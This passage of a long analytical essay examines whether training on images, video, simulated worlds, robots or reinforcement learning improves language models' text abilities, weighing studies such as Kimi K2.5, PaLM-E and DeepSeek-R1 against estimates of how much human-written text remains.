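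The experiments also differed in ways that could matter. Tong and colleagues used about ten times as much text as the later study, and their silent video came from several collections, including YouTube. The later study took eight frames from each clip in a collection of instructional videos with accompanying text. It also usually averaged perplexity over two collections, one of them unlike the training text. In Tong and colleagues' study, video helped only on text that resembled the training data, so averaging could turn a small gain into a small loss.

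The two studies also disagree about why realistic pictures do harm. Tong and colleagues attribute it to the wording of captions, while the later study attributes it to complexity, arguing that a model has to use more of its parameters to predict a photograph than a plain background. Caption wording alone doesn't easily explain the later study's results, because photographs made perplexity worse even though most of the pictures had no captions.

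Both causes could contribute. In another experiment, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* kept text at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of captioned images for the model to describe. Scores on language tests fell slightly as images were added, and the paper attributes most of this drop to the captions. Adding images for the model to generate changed the scores only slightly, in either direction.

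All of these effects are small compared with the effect of text. In trillion-token runs from the same study, a model trained on half text and half images had a perplexity of 15.98, and one trained on 90 per cent text had 15.48. When text stayed at half, perplexity stayed between 15.98 and 16.06 as captioned images for description rose from 5 to 45 per cent of the total and replaced images for generation. On the means view, a developer who can add another few hundred billion tokens should choose text if good text is available.

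### When the pictures arrive

The same study has some evidence on whether seeing images early improves a model's language, a possibility raised in the forum post on Gemini. It trained two mixture-of-experts models on two trillion tokens each. One received images from the start, while the other trained on text alone for the first 60 per cent of training, then received the same total number of image tokens over the remaining 40 per cent.

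The model that received images from the start averaged 52.9 per cent on 11 language benchmarks, compared with 51.8 for the model that received them later. Its perplexity was also lower, at 11.97 against 12.25. This is some evidence for native multimodal training, but it doesn't show that training on images early improves reasoning. The late model had a larger share of images in the last part of its training, so it may have had less practice with text just when its parameters were settling. Without a text-only version of the same model, we can't tell whether either schedule improved language ability or whether one just harmed it less.

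### What average perplexity can hide

Perplexity averages over every token, and very few tokens depend on knowing what something looks like, so even a huge improvement on those tokens would barely change it. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on this knowledge, and pictures double the probability the model gives to the correct token each time. That would save one bit on each of those tokens, or an average of 0.001 bits per token overall, and lower a perplexity of 16 by only about 0.01. The smallest change in the table of blank pictures and photographs is five times larger.

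So these experiments are good evidence about reading (a), the prediction of ordinary text, but weak evidence about reading (c), expert performance through text. Perplexity might look the same whether pictures made a model much better at advising a painter on the colours of a sunset or didn't help at all. An average across language benchmarks could also obscure a real benefit to physical reasoning. One of the 11 benchmarks in the Meta study tests everyday physical problems, but it has no more weight in the average than tests of trivia or pronouns.

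### Borrowing structure from a vision model

Gan and colleagues report a more positive result with a different method. They train the language model to organise captions the way an already trained vision model organises the matching photographs, without giving the language model any pictures.

The method builds on the finding by Huh and colleagues that better language models tend to agree more closely with vision models. Suppose a batch contains photographs of a retriever, a spaniel and a bus, each with a caption. The vision model's vectors show how similar each pair of photographs is, and the language model's vectors show the same for each pair of captions. A measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the two sets of similarities and gives a score S of up to 1 when they follow the same pattern. Gan and colleagues add the shortfall to the usual loss:

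loss = text loss + λ(1 − S)

The number λ sets how much alignment counts. It was 0.01 in pretraining, so text prediction remained by far the larger part of the task. The vision model doesn't change during training, and the finished language model runs without it.

The researchers pretrained the smallest version of GPT-2 in this way and averaged the results over five runs. With CKA, accuracy on COPA, a test of cause and effect with two options per question, rose from 62.2 to 66.5 per cent. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles fell from 54.7 to 53.3. Other gains were smaller. The score on the harder set of science questions rose from 18.1 to 18.4 per cent, but this isn't evidence of better reasoning, because most of those questions have four options and guessing would give about 25 per cent.

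COPA's public validation set has only 100 questions. If the researchers used that set, the most striking gain is about four questions. Their table gives no measure of the variation between runs. Pretraining lasted 7,000 steps with a batch size of 16, or about 16 hours on two processors, according to the supplement to *Seeing Helps Reasoning in Language Models*. A benefit after so little training could be like the one Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas found with small datasets, and it might fade as the model learned from more text.

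The study does include a control that the larger experiments lack, a language model aligned with an untrained vision model with random parameters. This language model did worse than one aligned with a trained vision model. Standard regularisers also did worse than the full method. So at least part of the gain seems to depend on what the vision model has learned, unlike the benefit of blank pictures.

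The language model may have learned more than visual information. The best teacher on six of eight tests was CLIP, a vision model that had already learned a good deal about language because it was trained to match photographs with captions. Teachers trained on images alone, such as DINOv2, also improved most scores, so captions can't be the whole explanation. A useful test would be to align the language model with another text model on the same captions. If that worked equally well, the gain would come from having a good teacher of any kind.

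Gan and colleagues also applied the method while fine-tuning seven existing models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning lasted only 100 steps. The largest gain was on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, where Llama-3-8B rose from 41.6 to 44.2 per cent, or about 35 more correct answers out of 1,300. The researchers tried three alignment measures and highlighted the best result for each model and test, so a developer who chooses one measure in advance should expect smaller gains.

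With CKA used throughout, which gives a fairer picture, six of the seven models improved on GSM8K, and the average gain across all seven was 1.1 points. Average gains on the other five tests were between 0.3 and 0.6 points, and some models got slightly worse on some of them. These gains are too consistent to dismiss as luck, but they are much smaller than the difference between a competent model and a superhuman one. They also don't clearly grow with model size. In a separate test of three Qwen models, the gains on the harder science questions were 0.1 points for the model with 3 billion parameters, 0.8 for 7 billion and 0.4 for 14 billion.

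The paper also reports that alignment and test scores rose together during pretraining, with correlations above 0.95. Almost anything that improves steadily during training would also correlate with test scores, so these correlations add little to the comparison with unaligned models.

Some examples seem to show visual knowledge that perplexity would hide. One question is how to push a child on a swing while sitting down. The ordinary model's answer is to tie a string to the bar at the top, while the aligned model's answer, which is correct, is to tie it to the seat. Another is how to turn trousers into shorts, and only the aligned model's answer is to cut them at the knees. But the researchers picked these examples from among the improvements, and they only tentatively suggest that alignment steadies a model's physical intuitions. The test scores don't clearly support this explanation. Learning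 from pictures should help with SWAG, which tests predictions of what will happen next in everyday scenes, but scores on it rose by only half a point on average. The largest gains were in arithmetic, which relies very little on visual knowledge.

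## Whether images and video can make up for a shortage of text

Images have added little to the language ability of models trained on plenty of text, but developers may soon run short of it. Tong and colleagues give this as a practical reason to train on images, arguing that good text is finite and nearly used up while the visual world offers an endless supply of data. On this argument, language models will need visual data to keep improving.

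Video can make up for a shortage of text only if a model learns from it some of what it would have learned from the missing text. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that text is scarce and video is plentiful.

### How much text is left

The research organisation Epoch AI has made the most detailed estimates of the supply of text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages, and an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page. After allowing for uncertainty in each figure, it estimates that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

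Much of this text is too poor to use. Villalobos and colleagues judged that, after removing duplicates, developers could train on 10 to 40 per cent of it without losing much performance. But developers can train on good text more than once, which the researchers treated as equivalent to having up to five times as much text. In its summary of the work, Epoch AI estimates the resulting stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

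The largest training sets were growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. They would run out about a year earlier if they overtrained their models, which means using more text than is most efficient for training so that a smaller, cheaper model reaches the same quality. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* put recent growth at a factor of 2.7 a year and concluded that human-written text might run out by 2030 but training data as a whole would not.

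Training sets in 2026 roughly fit the forecast. DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens are about a ninth of the stock, and at either growth rate training sets would grow ninefold in a little over two years. This is only a rough check, because some of those tokens may be repeated or machine-written, and the leading American companies don't publish their figures.

Villalobos and colleagues put the stock of images at the equivalent of 300 trillion text tokens and the stock of video at 1,350 trillion. The total is more than three times the raw text on the indexed web, yet they concluded that it was too little to prevent a shortage. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that images, video and audio could triple the data available. This more hopeful estimate is compatible with a shortage because training sets grow so fast. If demand grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, three times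 as much data lasts only about 15 months longer. Even that delay assumes that a model could use images, video and audio in place of text.

### What a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that text is too small a source by comparing a model with a young child. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes his arithmetic. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about one megabyte a second, so the child has received:

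16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^6 bytes ≈ 6 × 10^13 bytes

LeCun rounds this up to 10^14 bytes, about the size of the text used to train a large language model. A person would need 400,000 years to read that much text.

The result depends heavily on rough estimates. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records another version in which the two optic nerves together carry 20 megabytes a second and the model reads only 10^13 tokens at two bytes each, so the child has received 50 times as much data as the model rather than the same amount. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* puts all the text on the internet at 10^14 bytes. The indexed web alone holds about 17 times that much, according to Villalobos and colleagues' figures. At four bytes per token, 10^14 bytes is 25 trillion tokens, which is closer to the size of one current training set.

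A more serious objection is that the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much a learner can use. An uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 150,000 bytes, as much as 25,000 words of English. A photograph of a sunset records one sky in more detail than any writer would attempt, while 25,000 words could explain why the sky reddens, how painters have mixed the colours and what the sunset means in a dozen poems. A second photograph taken a moment later would add another 150,000 bytes but almost no new information. Images also carry very little information per byte about abstract subjects such as contract law, unless they show a page of text.

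LeCun accepts that video is redundant but considers this an advantage. In self-supervised learning, a model learns by predicting one part of its data from another, so the parts have to be related. Each frame of a sunset video helps to predict the next, and a model that predicts them well has learned something about how the sun moves. Random noise contains no such relations, so a model could store any amount of it and learn nothing. This is a good reason to expect video to teach a model about motion, but not about grammar or law.

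LeCun's claim is about the physical world. According to Le's notes, he argues that text is too scarce and carries too little data for a model "to learn how the world works". He does not propose feeding pixels to a language model. According to The Next Web, he thinks a model that predicts every pixel produces a blurry average, because a scene can continue in too many ways. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract representation of the scene and ignores unpredictable details. His argument therefore supports the intrinsic view better than the use of video as a substitute for text.

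The comparison does raise the question of why children need far fewer words than a model to learn to talk. Children blind from birth also learn to talk, so sight isn't essential. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes LeCun pointing to touch in their case. Touch probably does teach them a great deal about objects, but if it can replace sight so well, the number of bytes passing through the eyes can't explain why children need fewer words.

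### What scaling laws say about mixing modalities

Researchers find a scaling law by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, then fitting a formula to the results. They can use the formula to predict how a larger model would do. A common form is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little data. The fitting procedure sets E, A, B, α and β. A larger β means the loss from limited data shrinks faster as the data grow.

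In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues fitted this law separately to seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech and computer code. They ran more than 250 experiments, each with 5 billion to 100 billion tokens. β was 0.22 for text and 0.13 for images without captions. With those values, halving the loss from limited data takes about 23 times as much text, or about 200 times as many images.

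They then trained models on pairs of modalities, with half the tokens from each, and fitted a second law:

L(N, Dᵢ, Dⱼ) = [L(N, Dᵢ) + L(N, Dⱼ)] / 2 − Cᵢⱼ + Aᵢⱼ/N^αᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ/(|Dᵢ| + |Dⱼ|)^βᵢⱼ

- Dᵢ and Dⱼ are the datasets for modalities i and j, and |Dᵢ| and |Dⱼ| are their sizes in tokens.
- The part in square brackets, divided by two, is the average loss of two separate models, one for each modality.
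- Cᵢⱼ is the most that the two modalities can help each other, which the researchers call synergy.
- Aᵢⱼ/N^αᵢⱼ is the loss from competition for the model's parameters.
- Bᵢⱼ/(|Dᵢ| + |Dⱼ|)^βᵢⱼ is the loss from competition during training, when improving at one modality can interfere with the other.

Training on both modalities lowers the average loss when C is greater than the sum of the two competition terms. If C is 0.10 and the competition terms are 0.08 and 0.06, mixing raises the average loss by 0.04. If a larger model and more data halve both competition terms, mixing lowers the loss by 0.03. Because C is constant while the competition terms shrink, the law implies that any pair of modalities with a positive C will eventually benefit from mixing. This prediction follows from the formula the researchers chose, so it needs testing at large sizes.

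Aghajanyan and colleagues ran one such test with speech and text. Their law predicted that the benefit of training on both would outweigh the competition between them at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, and it did better than separate speech and text models, as predicted.

This prediction is impressive, but it is only weak evidence about images. Speech is already language, so a model can easily use what it learns from text for speech, and vice versa. The law also predicts the average loss over speech and text, which could fall because training on text helped with speech, even if training on speech didn't help with text. Tong and colleagues later found a similar imbalance between text and images.

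Shukor and colleagues fitted the simpler law to natively multimodal models that take in images and text but produce only text. Across 457 models with up to 4 billion active parameters, the loss fell with computing power C as C^−0.049, almost exactly the C^−0.048 reported for GPT-3. Models trained on both images and text therefore still followed the usual pattern, and they didn't improve noticeably faster. But D in their law counts image and text tokens together, and they didn't train matching text-only models, so the law can't show how much text an image token is worth.

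Tong and colleagues studied how developers should divide extra computing power between a larger model and more data. They trained models of several sizes at each of several computing budgets and found the best size for each budget. In ordinary models, the best amount of text grew as C^0.53 and that of visual data as C^0.63, where C is the computing power used for training. A developer with 100 times the computing power would want about 12 times as much text but 18 times as much visual data.

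This gap widens as models grow. The ideal ratio of visual data to text is 14 times higher at 100 billion parameters than at 1 billion, and 51 times higher at a trillion. A mixture-of-experts design halves the gap between the exponents, which become 0.59 for text and 0.64 for visual data. Tong and colleagues conclude that vision is more "data-hungry" than language. Shukor and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because the two training mixtures with the most captioned images required faster growth in data than the other two.

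The exponents describe how much visual data a model needs to predict images well, and don't show that language models need a lot of it. If anything, this weakens the case for video as a substitute for text, since a model would use much of the available video to learn to predict images.

### An exchange rate between images and text

The argument from scarcity comes down to how much text an image token can replace. A simple formula makes this explicit:

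effective text = text tokens + k × image tokens

Here k is the number of text tokens that one image token is worth. Nobody has measured it, so the values here are illustrative. If k is 0.01, 10^15 image tokens add the equivalent of 10^13 text tokens, and if k is 0, they add nothing. The table shows how long those images would postpone a shortage, given Epoch's estimated stock of 300 trillion text tokens and growth of 2.4 times a year.

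| k (illustrative) | Text-equivalent tokens added | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.01 | 10^13 | about two weeks |
| 0.1 | 10^14 | about four months |
| 1 | 10^15 | about 20 months |

The pretraining experiments make it very unlikely that an image token helps a model learn to predict text about as much as a text token does. In the trillion-token runs of *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, a model trained on 90 per cent text predicted text better than one trained on half text and half images. If image and text tokens helped equally, the two models should have done about equally well.

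For ordinary text prediction, k seems to be close to zero. Silent video slightly helped Tong and colleagues' model on one collection of text and slightly hurt it on another, so k could even be negative, which would mean that images did harm. The finding that blank pictures helped more than photographs also makes it harder to attribute small gains to what the images showed.

Using a single value of k is a simplification, and k might be higher in some conditions. Earlier experiments found that images helped most when a model had very little text, but a developer who has used up 300 trillion tokens has trained on a great deal of it. Larger models might do better if competition between modalities shrinks with size, as Aghajanyan and colleagues' law predicts. None of these experiments used a model close to the size of the leading ones.

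Better-matched data might also raise k. The blog post *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text* attributes the lack of transfer to how much captions leave out. Its description of one photograph of a boat between mountains runs to more than 90 words and still omits most of the detail. The post predicts that the best multimodal systems will learn mainly from video and sound, which match each other naturally, and will use text only to communicate with people.

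The most useful part of a video for a language model may be its speech. People say a great deal that they never write down, and developers can transcribe it into text that is about as useful per token as any other. That would ease a shortage of text without requiring the model to process images.

### Synthetic text and reinforcement learning

Images compete for developers' money and computing power with other sources of training data, such as synthetic text, which one model writes for another to learn from. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. They calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words a year, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

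Synthetic text is easy to produce in quantity, but a model that learns from another model's writing also learns that model's mistakes and habits. After several rounds of this, the text can become repetitive and unrealistic. Mixing in human writing reduces the problem. Synthetic data work best when a program can check them, as with mathematical proofs or code, because developers can then discard whatever is wrong.

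Reinforcement learning makes fuller use of such checks. A model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The developer needs problems and a way to mark the answers, but not a written solution to each problem. *AI in 2030* describes this as using computing power to generate data, and suggests that training could keep growing this way even if the supply of human-written data grows much more slowly.

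In 2026 developers use both methods to train leading models. DeepSeek-V4, for example, performed almost as well as the best models after learning partly from other models' outputs. This doesn't show what will happen once human text runs out, but its developers evidently haven't yet needed images to keep improving their models.

Developers may also learn to get more from each token. A forum commenter in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* expects a shortage of text to cause some trouble at 2026 levels of computing power and a lot of trouble by 2028 to 2030. The commenter adds that most published research assumed unlimited data, so a few years of work on data efficiency might avoid the problem. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to overcome the shortage and considered synthetic data one of the most promising ways to do so.

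There is much better evidence that synthetic text and reinforcement learning improve a model's reasoning than that images do. But these methods are weaker where there is no automatic way to check the answer, as with good prose or practical advice, and they can't easily supply facts that no one has recorded. A model could write many essays about dusty sunsets without learning what colour the sky turns just above the horizon, which a few hours of video would show. Video is therefore more promising as a source of missing facts about the physical world than as a bulk replacement for text, provided that a model can put what it sees into words.

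## Learning by acting in visual tasks, simulated worlds and robots

A video of a painter mixing pigments shows the result of one mixture. It doesn't show what would have happened with less red, unless the painter tried that too. A learner that can act could use less red and see the result. People who argue that language models need embodiment often mean this kind of learning, but the term "embodiment" covers perceptual input, feedback on the learner's own actions, and a physical body without distinguishing them. Many kinds of training supply only one or two of these.

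| Kind of training | Perceptual input | Feedback on own actions | Physical body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching videos | yes | no | no |
| Writing programs and running them | no | yes | no |
| Playing a video game from the screen | yes | yes | no |
| Copying a robot's recorded movements | yes | no | yes |
| Practising on a robot by trial and error | yes | yes | yes |

If a model got better at language after practising on a robot, any of the three could be the reason. *Gym-V* (2026) separates perception from feedback. Its agents learned by reinforcement in two games, Minesweeper and Frozen Lake, and two single-step puzzles. Some agents received only an image of the current state, while others also received a caption describing it. The captioned agents learned better in all four tasks. In a longest-path puzzle, the image-only agent made little progress, while the captioned agent soon neared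 the best possible score. The feedback was good enough to learn from, but the image-only agent couldn't extract the relevant facts from the image.

### Kimi K2.5

The most direct evidence that practising visual tasks can improve a model's text ability comes from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot turned a text model, Kimi K2, into one that handles images and video. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens of text. Moonshot connected a vision encoder to a nearly finished version of it and trained the combination on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and visual data. The model had therefore learned from trillions of tokens of text before it received any images, although the paper calls it a native multimodal model.

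Moonshot then fine-tuned the model on text alone. In these examples, the model handled images by writing Python code, for instance to estimate an object's size from its pixels. Moonshot next used reinforcement learning to train the model on visual tasks, which included locating and counting objects, reading charts and documents, and solving science and mathematics problems filtered to ensure they required the picture. In counting tasks, the reward depended on how far the answer was from the true number. The model received perceptual input and feedback during this training but had no body.

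Moonshot tested the model on text before and after this stage:

| Text test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| LongBench v2 (questions about long documents) | 56.7% | 58.9% |

Moonshot's explanation is that the visual tasks improved the model's calibration, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy, on questions that involve extracting structured information. Counting the entries in a written list, for example, is a little like counting objects in a photograph. The explanation is plausible for LongBench v2, where the answers are somewhere in a long document, but less so for GPQA-Diamond, which mostly tests scientific knowledge and reasoning. The paper reports no calibration measurements to support it.

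The paper also lacks the most important control, a copy of the model given the same amount of extra reinforcement learning on text tasks. Without it, nobody can tell whether the pictures mattered or the model just benefited from more practice at working through problems. The scores had room to rise, since the released model, which also went through reinforcement learning on text and images together, scored 87.1, 87.6 and 61.0 on the same three tests.

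Chance could also explain some of the gains. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so a gain of 2.1 points is about four more correct answers. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, and its gain of 1.7 points, or roughly 200 more correct answers, is much harder to attribute to chance.

A separate experiment in the paper varied when images were introduced during pretraining but kept the total amounts of text and images the same.

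| Images introduced | Share of images from then on | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| Halfway through | 20% | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| After 80% of training | 50% | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

Early mixing did best overall, as in Meta's pretraining study, but neither study included a text-only version to show whether early images helped or just did less harm than late ones. The training curves make the second explanation quite likely. When images were added late, text scores dropped and then gradually recovered, so the late versions had less time to recover before training ended.

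### Looking for the same effect elsewhere

Other researchers have had mixed results. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) tested models on text after reinforcement learning on multimodal data. Scores rose on MMLU-Pro and on SuperGPQA, another broad test of knowledge, but fell on GSM8K and MATH-500, which test mathematics. Rewarding perception and reasoning separately made the losses smaller. The rise on MMLU-Pro is consistent with Moonshot's result, but the losses in mathematics show that visual practice doesn't improve every text ability.

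*Long Grounded Thoughts* (2025) reports a larger gain. The 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Omni scored 4.07 points higher on MMLU-Pro after fine-tuning on reasoning problems about images. But the training examples included long written chains of reasoning, from which a model could learn a lot without using the images.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, tested how much of the benefit of visual reinforcement learning comes from the pictures. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems, using the real diagrams in some runs and a plain grey image in others, then tested every version with real diagrams. Before this training, the model got 17.5 per cent right. Training with real diagrams raised its score by 23.8 percentage points, and training with grey images raised it by 12.5. For a 7-billion-parameter model, grey images produced 78 per cent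 of the gain from real diagrams.

Grey images still produced about half the gain on questions where the original 3-billion-parameter model had already given a readable answer, so learning the right answer format doesn't explain the gain from grey images. Visual problems can therefore teach a model a good deal that doesn't depend on what the pictures show, and those lessons are the most likely to carry over to text.

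Training with grey images barely helped when questions could only be answered by looking at the picture. Ye and colleagues made plots of labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest one. Training with real plots raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.5 to 87.5 per cent on plots more crowded than any it had trained on. In a comparison of real and grey plots after 30 training steps, the grey ones had produced almost no gain. Moonshot's filtering may have made its tasks more like these plot questions. But Ye and colleagues tested their models only on pictures, so their results don't show which kind of visual practice improves answers about text.

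Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, found that reinforcement learning on visual problems mainly changed a model's middle and later layers. Freezing those layers removed the benefit, and merging the changed layers into another model transferred it. They concluded that the training reliably improves reasoning and its connection with visual input, but not perception in general. Transfer also works from text to images. *VOLD* (2025) improved a model's reasoning about images by training it only on text problems, with a text-only model as its teacher.

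If the skill that text and images share is reasoning, models should learn it from text problems at least as well as from pictures, and developers have plenty of text problems. So extra practice is the most likely explanation for K2.5's gains. A developer could check this by training separate copies of one model with equal amounts of reinforcement learning on real pictures, grey pictures or text, then testing every copy on text.

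### Drawing pictures while reasoning

People often sketch while working on a problem, and a model that can generate images could do the same. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) tried this on puzzles posed entirely in words. In one puzzle, the solver has to imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. The researchers wrote 48 new puzzles like this and adapted 12 from a 1989 experiment. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended picture, and the researchers' own ratings carried half the weight.

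A hundred people, who heard the instructions and weren't allowed to draw, averaged 2.85. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.65, GPT-5 averaged 3.35 and OpenAI's o3 averaged 3.13, though o3's lead over people wasn't significant at the study's corrected threshold. When o3 generated a picture at each step, its score fell to 2.77. Drawing made no significant difference to the scores of GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. More written reasoning helped, and GPT-5's score rose from 2.04 at the lowest setting to 3.35 at the highest.

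These models did better at a visual puzzle by writing about it than by drawing it. McCarty and Morales suggest that faulty drawings may explain this, since image generators are poor at combining parts in the right arrangement. They also note that one of the hundred participants reported no mental imagery and had the fifth-highest score.

The result doesn't show that learning from images is unnecessary for such puzzles, because the models that beat people all accept images. The open models, which included the text model DeepSeek R1, scored below people. In the closest thing to a matched comparison, Qwen 3 averaged 1.58 and its vision-language relative Qwen 3 VL averaged 1.99. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11), but we would expect a gap like this if a model learned something about shapes from images that it could then use in text.

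Drawing does help with some problems that come with pictures. In *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of a model that produces both text and images. One version described each intermediate state in words, another drew it, and a third left it implicit. Drawing was clearly better for predicting where the holes would be when a punched sheet of paper was unfolded, following a bouncing ball, and working out how a stack of cubes looked from another side. In the paper-folding task, drawing matched the accuracy of verbal descriptions with less than a quarter of the training examples. It gave no clear advantage in mazes or in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid.

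The paper offers a mathematical reason for this pattern. An intermediate picture can reduce uncertainty about the next step of reasoning by no more than the information the picture carries about the state of the problem or the information the next step needs, whichever is smaller. In a five-by-five maze, specifying a position takes log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits, and "row 3, column 2" conveys all of it, so a picture can't add anything useful. The outline of a half-unfolded sheet is much harder to put into words, so a picture could add a lot.

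These models needed special training before their drawings helped, and current models don't reliably benefit from their own sketches without it. *MentisOculi* (2026) tested leading models on five visual puzzles that are hard to describe in words, and none of its methods for adding images to their reasoning reliably beat reasoning in text.

In *Optical Reasoning*, Bian, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took existing written reasoning, printed it as an image, and gave the image to the model in place of the text. At about the same number of tokens, GPT-5.1 averaged 78.1 per cent with the images and 77.2 per cent with the text across five sets of questions. The method can save computing power, because an image can fit the same words into fewer tokens. But the reasoning had already been done, so the result doesn't show that pictures help a model to think.

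### Household simulators and robots

In earlier experiments, embodied training reduced language ability much more in a smaller model than in a larger one. *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google model that received camera images and robot sensor readings alongside text and wrote instructions for a robot to carry out. The version with 12 billion parameters lost 87.3 per cent of its original performance at generating language, while the version with 562 billion lost 3.9 per cent.

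Robot data made up only about 9 per cent of PaLM-E's training mixture, and most of the rest was images paired with text, so this result is not strong evidence that embodiment damages language in small models. The loss probably came from forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. Larger models have more spare parameters and forget less. PaLM-E also learned from recorded data, so it never got feedback on its own actions.

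*Language Models Meet World Models* (Xiang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) instead reported a gain. The researchers used VirtualHome, a simulated house in which a character can open cupboards, carry objects and switch things on. They recorded a search program looking for ways to complete chores such as setting the table, and the character wandering at random. They then turned the records into written exercises, such as planning a chore or working out where an object had ended up, and fine-tuned text-only models on them. Average performance on 18 tasks rose by 64 per cent relative to the original models.

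To prevent forgetting, they used a method called elastic weight consolidation. It adds a penalty to the loss for every parameter that training changes:

penalty = λ × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is a parameter's old value, θᵢ is its new value, and Fᵢ is the Fisher information, which in this case measures how much the model's earlier abilities depend on that parameter. The number λ sets the penalty's overall strength. The penalty keeps parameters that matter a lot to those abilities close to their old values and lets the less important ones change freely.

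The models in this experiment learned from synthetic text written from a simulator's records. They had no images or body, and the search program chose the actions. The result is good evidence that ordinary text leaves out useful facts about chores, and that text can supply those facts once somebody writes them down. Many of the 18 tasks closely resembled the training exercises, so the average is weak evidence about other kinds of writing. Models can also learn from a simulator only the physics that its designers built in, so one that treats paint as a single flat colour would not help the painter.

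More recent work on robots has concentrated on preventing control training from damaging a model's existing abilities. *ChatVLA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that training a vision-language model to control a robot overwrote the connections it had learned between images and text. The researchers preserved more of its conversational ability by teaching control first, then bringing back ordinary image and text data, and by giving the two kinds of task partly separate parameters. But they measured understanding mostly with questions about pictures, and preserving an existing ability does not show that movement improves it.

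### Whether copying people sets a ceiling

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, give a more general reason to think that language models need experience. They argue that a system trained to imitate people can become competent at many things but can't go far beyond people, because new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from what people have written. To find them, a system has to act and learn from what happens.

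They illustrate this by imagining models trained on human thought from different periods. A model trained on ideas from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits. One from 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics, and one from the last century might use quantum mechanics. Each advance required people to test their ideas against the world, so a model that only imitated the writing of its time could not have made the next advance.

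The mathematics of pretraining partly supports the argument. A model reaches the lowest possible loss only when its probabilities exactly match those of human writing. Suppose 40 per cent of writers answer a question correctly and the other 60 per cent all make the same mistake. A perfect predictor that samples from its probabilities will be right 40 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning with checked answers rewards correctness instead, so its ideal model is always right.

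But imitation limits a model less than this example suggests. If 60 per cent of writers get each question right, a model that always picks the most likely answer will get every question right, and so do better than most of the people it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. A model trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 played at a level of about 1,500 when it chose its most likely moves. Averaging cancelled out mistakes that different players made in different positions. It can't cancel out a mistake that nearly everyone makes, and a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them.

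A language model can also combine knowledge that no single person has. Someone who had read every published chemistry paper, painting manual and weather record could presumably give better advice about sunsets than any living painter, without discovering anything new. The ceiling therefore matters most where nobody has recorded the answer or most people who wrote about the question were wrong.

Silver and Sutton's argument does not require the experience to be physical. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning, with feedback only from the proof checker. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International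 Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a similar gain in a language model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained version of its text model V3, with rewards for correct answers and the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. But R1-Zero's writing was hard to read, and it sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. Feedback on its answers had made the model much better at expert work done through text but, if anything, worse at using language. DeepSeek had to add examples of readable writing to repair this.

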